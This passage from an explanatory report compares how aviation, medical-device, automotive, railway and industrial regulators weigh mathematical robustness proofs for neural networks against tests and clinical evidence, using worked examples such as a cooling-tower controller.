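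The European record is less clear. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA thought its framework made a first approval possible in 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected one by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper lists guidance, proposed rules and research projects, but no approved product.

Collins had shown with EASA that proofs are possible, but it obtained the FAA's agreement with tests. This was reasonable at level D. A network with few inputs might well be easy to verify, but the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation, so a proof that small input changes don't affect the recommended altitude would add little safety.

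The case for proof is strongest at levels A and B, where a failure could destroy the aircraft or seriously injure people, but EASA has said that it will initially accept only systems whose machine-learning parts are below level B. The first release of the joint standard has the same limit. If an authority wanted statistical evidence that major failures meet the usual target of at most one in 100,000 hours, showing this with 99% confidence would take about 460,000 failure-free hours. A hundred simulators running at normal speed could complete those hours in a little over six months, if they represented real flights well. For a target of one in a billion hours, the same simulators would need more than 5,000 years.

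Companies therefore have little reason to pay for proofs at the levels where they can now apply for approval, and they cannot submit them at the levels where tests are inadequate. An authority could change this by asking for a proof alongside the usual tests for a level C network with few inputs. If the proof and the tests disagreed, the authority would learn something about both methods before a level A system depended on either.

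## What do regulators of medical devices, cars and railways ask for?

Regulators of medical devices, cars and railways ask mainly for clinical studies, structured safety arguments and evidence of careful development. None appears to require a robustness proof for a neural network, or to have published a decision accepting or rejecting one. Railway standards come closest to requiring such a proof, because they recommend mathematical proof for the most critical conventional software.

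### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists what a company should submit for a device that uses AI. It is still a draft, but Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for the next twelve months. The final version will not be binding, so a company may use another approach that satisfies the law.

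The draft recommends that the company test the network on independent data and, where the risk justifies it, assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". The sections on validation and cybersecurity don't set a value for ε or mention formal proof.

The FDA treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter and calls them "model evasion". The security tests it asks for include fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed data to see whether it misbehaves, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Neither is a good way to find adversarial examples. An altered scan is still a valid image file, and random changes don't reliably reveal the ones an attacker would choose.

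The FDA suggests countering model evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs look as expected. It wants companies to explain how they deal with any resulting loss of accuracy. The same request would apply to certified training, which usually reduces accuracy more than adversarial training does.

The FDA's general guidance on device cybersecurity, whose current version dates from February 2026, also recommends testing. It lists "robustness" under malformed and unexpected inputs, so the word means something different there than in research on adversarial examples. The guidance also recommends that companies report who did the penetration testing and how independent the testers were of the designers.

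That guidance gives a good reason to take a verifier's counterexamples seriously. A company may leave a fault alone in ordinary software testing because it rarely matters, but the same fault may need fixing in security testing because an attacker can trigger it deliberately. Adversarial examples are faults of this kind, since ordinary use hardly ever produces them. The FDA also asks companies to consider attacks that could harm many patients at once. If every hospital runs an identical copy of a network, an altered input that fools one copy will normally fool them all.

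The FDA encourages companies to discuss new validation methods early through its Q-Submission programme, which gives them feedback before they apply. This would be the natural way for a company to find out whether a proof could replace some of the tests with noisy images.

The FDA would need the exact weights to check such a proof. The draft asks for "model parameters" and for enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent model. An equivalent model would not be enough, because networks trained with the same recipe can differ greatly in provable robustness.

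### Why clinical evidence outweighs proof

A medical regulator mainly wants to know whether a device helps patients. For software that helps doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. The FDA suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also wants separate results for different patient groups and equipment types, because a good average can hide poor performance in one group.

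A robustness proof can't answer these questions, because a stable answer may still be wrong or of no use to a doctor.

In an invented example, 10,000 scans include 100 tumours. Doctors find 80 without the device and 88 with it. The company then replaces the network with one that is easier to verify but less accurate, and doctors find 84. The new network is better for patients only if noise or attacks would make doctors miss more than four extra tumours with the old one. If scanner noise causes only one extra miss, doctors still find 87 with the old network, so it is the better medical device despite its weaker certificate.

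The usual route to the US market, 510(k), also makes it harder for the regulator to demand a robustness proof. The company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device had no such proof, the company can argue that its own doesn't need one either, unless the new network raises different safety questions.

A proof might be more useful after the first approval. The FDA lets companies agree with it on certain future changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". A company could promise to repeat the proofs after each retraining and hold back any version whose certified accuracy has fallen. This check would need no new patients, but it would miss changes that make the network less accurate without making it less stable.

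### Medical devices in Europe

In the EU, most medical devices that use AI need approval from a notified body, according to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025). The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its technical documentation, including clinical evidence. Once the AI Act's requirements apply to these devices, the notified body will have to take them into account in the same assessment.

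According to MDCG, the rules leave manufacturers some freedom to choose validation methods. A manufacturer may therefore submit a proof, but still has to supply the clinical evidence. MDCG also notes that medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Their manufacturers therefore can't meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with that law instead.

Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a questionnaire from two associations of notified bodies, gives a better idea of what assessors look for. It is voluntary, doesn't yet cover the AI Act and concentrates on the manufacturer's processes. Each approval remains a case-by-case decision. The questionnaire does not name formal verification, but a verifier could help to answer several of its questions:

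| What the notified bodies ask | What a verifier could contribute |
|---|---|
| Has the manufacturer hardened the algorithm against adversarial attacks? | Certified accuracy before and after the hardening |
| How did the manufacturer determine the boundaries of safe operation? | Proved limits on the output over a stated range of inputs |
| For data in tables, how far would individual features have to change to alter the prediction? | The exact distance for each feature |
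| If the model moves to another programming language or runtime, which checks will the manufacturer repeat? | New proofs, together with a limit on rounding differences |

The question about data in tables is the best match. A network that estimates a patient's risk from age, blood pressure and eight laboratory results has only ten inputs, so a complete verifier has a good chance of finishing. A doctor could also understand the answer and judge whether a small change in blood pressure should move a patient from "high risk" to "low risk". However, Team-NB and IG-NB cite no law or standard for this question, so a manufacturer would probably face no penalty for a vague answer.

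The notified bodies are stricter about devices that keep learning in use, and currently refuse to approve them unless the manufacturer ensures that the device stays within the limits of its original validation.

Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body can ask to see a trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable checks have proved insufficient. A manufacturer that relies on a proof would do better to offer the network's weights from the start.

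### Three standards for cars

Standards for road vehicles divide hazards by their cause, and a robustness certificate helps with only some of them.

ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. At levels C and D, it recommends formal verification as one method of checking units of software, though this is not its strongest level of recommendation. At level D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is less than one per 100 million hours. The standard gives no such rate for software.

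A robustness proof assumes that the hardware stores the weights correctly. The two-ReLU network from earlier has a margin of 0.6 − h1 + 2·h2, which we proved never drops below 0.1. In the 32-bit floating-point format, the number 2 is stored as one 1 and thirty-one 0s. If a hardware fault flips that 1, the weight on h2 becomes 0 and the margin at x = 1 drops from 0.6 to −0.4. The proof still holds for the original network, but not for the one the car is now running. Error-correcting memory would protect against this fault.

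ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when low sun blinds a camera or a network misreads an unusual vehicle. One of its aims is to reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations. A verifier can help by finding a counterexample, because engineers can then study the failure and fix it, but a proof covers only the situations that someone thought to specify.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in vehicles. Fink, Adiego and colleagues report in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that it and two general documents on AI, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469, recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. The paper also describes a recommended division of labour, in which a safety engineer defines the requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into precise limits, and a specialist in formal methods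 translates those limits into a form a verifier can read. The three may have to repeat this several times, partly because they use different technical languages.

This is the clearest support for proof in the automotive field, but it is only a recommendation. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 also leave deliberate attacks to separate vehicle cybersecurity rules, mainly ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155. A manufacturer might therefore have to present the same proof twice, once as evidence about camera noise and once as evidence about attacks.

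### The UN rules on driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One set, a UN Regulation, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, can also be used by countries such as the United States, where manufacturers declare their own compliance.

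Manufacturers have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the Global Technical Regulation, lists the main requirements:

- a safety management system, which covers how the company finds and controls risks
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case for the complete driving task
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles go into use

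The summary doesn't mention mathematical proof. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft does not prescribe a single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who helped lead the work, told the UN forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

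Under this approach, a manufacturer can include a certificate without waiting for a change in the rules. It can also leave one out, and two authorities may reach different conclusions about the same evidence. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not the "definitive validation of this technology".

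### Where a certificate would enter the safety case

In the earlier braking example, a robustness proof supported one step of the safety case, the claim that camera noise doesn't cause the network to miss a pedestrian. The UN rules suggest two other points where an assessor could examine or use a certificate.

Draft guidance on the rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible. A manufacturer that relies on a simulator has to show that the simulator resembles real driving closely enough. An assessor could ask for the same kind of evidence about ε. If the proof allows for noise of up to 2 steps per colour value, the manufacturer should measure how often the real camera's noise exceeds that limit. Even if it does so in only one picture in 10,000, a camera taking 30 pictures a second will produce about 11 an hour that the proof doesn't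 cover.

Manufacturers could use certificates that the car checks while driving to monitor cars after sale. A Lipschitz check shows, for each picture, whether the network's margin is large enough to certify its answer, and the manufacturer could record how often the check fails. If the failure rate rose from one picture in 1,000 to one in 100 after a supplier changed the camera lens, the manufacturer would have a reason to investigate well before any accident was reported. The check would not reveal pictures on which the network is confidently wrong, so it could only supplement other monitoring.

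### Railways already accept proofs

Railway engineers have used mathematical proof for critical software for decades, including the safety software of Paris's driverless Metro line 14, which opened in 1998. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, highly recommends formal methods at its two highest integrity levels, and its successor, EN 50716, still recommends them. An assessor independent of the development team examines the evidence.

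This experience does not carry over easily to neural networks. At every safety-related level, EN 50128 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults. That advice is about software that repairs its own errors, so it doesn't settle whether a network may be used to recognise signals or obstacles.

A more general objection appears on LogicalHacking, the website of a formal verification research group. Proof methods for conventional software usually compare readable source code with a specification, but a neural network has no readable description of its behaviour, only weights learned in training.

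As in aviation, the lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle than the network's unreadable weights. The designers of Metro line 14 could write down when a train must stop, but nobody can define a person on the track in terms of pixels.

A first railway application would therefore probably have few inputs. For example, a network might estimate a train's speed from sensors on several wheels, some of which may be slipping. Engineers could require that the estimate never fall more than 2 km/h below the true speed as long as at least two wheels grip the rail. A verifier could check this over the full speed range, given a mathematical description of how slipping wheels behave.

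Railway assessors would also want to know why they should trust the verifier. LogicalHacking lists work by Brucker and Stell on verifying networks in Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program similar to Rocq. Such evidence resembles what railway assessors already know, but it still requires a good specification.

### A cooling tower shows when proof is easier

Complete verification suits industrial controllers better than camera systems, because a controller often has few inputs and engineers know the physics of the plant. Fink and colleagues describe work at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, on a neural network that controls a cooling tower. Earlier researchers there had verified several of the network's properties, including which fan speeds it can output.

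A simple invented controller shows how this works. Its only input is the outdoor temperature t, between 0 and 40 °C, and it sets the fan speed as a percentage:

speed = 5·ReLU(t − 20) − 5·ReLU(t − 36)

To find out whether the fan can ever run faster than 90%, we ask a verifier to prove that it can't. A counterexample would be a temperature at which it does. The proof succeeds because the fan's speed stops rising at 80%, when the temperature reaches 36 °C. The successful proof reveals a problem, since the plant can never use its full cooling power.

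The safety requirement usually applies to the plant rather than the fan. In Fink and colleagues' example, the temperature must never exceed 60 °C. The network's decisions affect the temperature, which affects its next decision, so verifying this limit normally requires the closed-loop methods described earlier. Those methods often cover only a limited time, but known physics sometimes allows a shortcut.

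Suppose a second network sets the fan speed once a minute from the water temperature. Without the fan, the water heats up by at most 4 degrees a minute. The fan removes 6 degrees a minute at full speed and proportionately less at lower speeds. We use a verifier to prove that the network always runs the fan at 70% of full speed or more when the water is between 56 and 60 °C.

- Below 56 °C, the water can gain at most 4 degrees in the next minute, so it stays below 60 °C even without the fan.
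- From 56 to 60 °C, the fan removes at least 4.2 degrees a minute, so the water cools by at least 0.2 degrees.

Water that starts at or below 60 °C therefore stays there for as long as these assumptions hold. The verifier had to examine only one input over a range of 4 degrees.

This example also avoids the problem of choosing ε, because the allowance for error comes from the thermometer's data sheet. If the thermometer can be wrong by 1 degree, a true temperature between 56 and 60 °C may appear as anything from 55 to 61 °C, so we have the verifier cover that wider range. The assumptions about heating and cooling still need measurements, especially on hot days, when the fan is less effective.

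Power grids offer similar conditions because the laws of electricity determine how current flows and operators know the limits of their lines. But grids have many more inputs, so verification takes more work.

A proof that a neural network is robust does not by itself create a route to approval. Fink and colleagues point out that IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not cover neural networks in the systems that shut a plant down in an emergency. An operator could still use a verified network for ordinary control and keep a conventional shutdown system as a backup.

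### The fields compared

| Field | Is a deliberate attacker in scope? | Is there a numerical failure target? | Can the assessor see the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | Yes, under cybersecurity | No general target; the company justifies its own | Probably, since the FDA's draft asks for model parameters |
| Medical devices, EU | Yes | No general target; the manufacturer justifies its own | Under the AI Act, if other checks prove insufficient |
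| Cars | Yes, mostly under separate cybersecurity rules | For random hardware failures, but not for software | Depends on what the manufacturer and authority agree |
| Railways | Yes, mostly under separate security standards | For complete safety functions, but not for software | No settled practice for neural networks |
| Industrial control | Yes, in the plant's security assessment | For safety functions such as emergency shutdown | Easily, if the operator trained the network |

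The rules in all three fields cover attacks, but security specialists and safety engineers often assess the evidence separately. Security specialists may accept that a worst-case proof is relevant but object that a real attacker wouldn't keep input changes within ε. Safety engineers may accept an ε based on sensor measurements but see no need for a worst-case result. A manufacturer should therefore decide which claim the proof supports before submitting it.

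At the highest railway integrity level, a safety function must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. A proof of local robustness can't show that a system meets this target, because it gives no failure rate per hour. But the cooling-tower proof covers every temperature the controller can encounter, so the remaining risk comes from the thermometer, the fan and the computer, whose failure rates engineers know how to estimate.

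Access to the weights matters most when the evidence is a proof, but companies may refuse to hand over weights that were expensive to train. An independent laboratory could check the proof under a confidentiality agreement and send the authority only the result and a digital fingerprint of the weights. The authority would have to trust the laboratory and would need a way to confirm that the product contains the network with that fingerprint.
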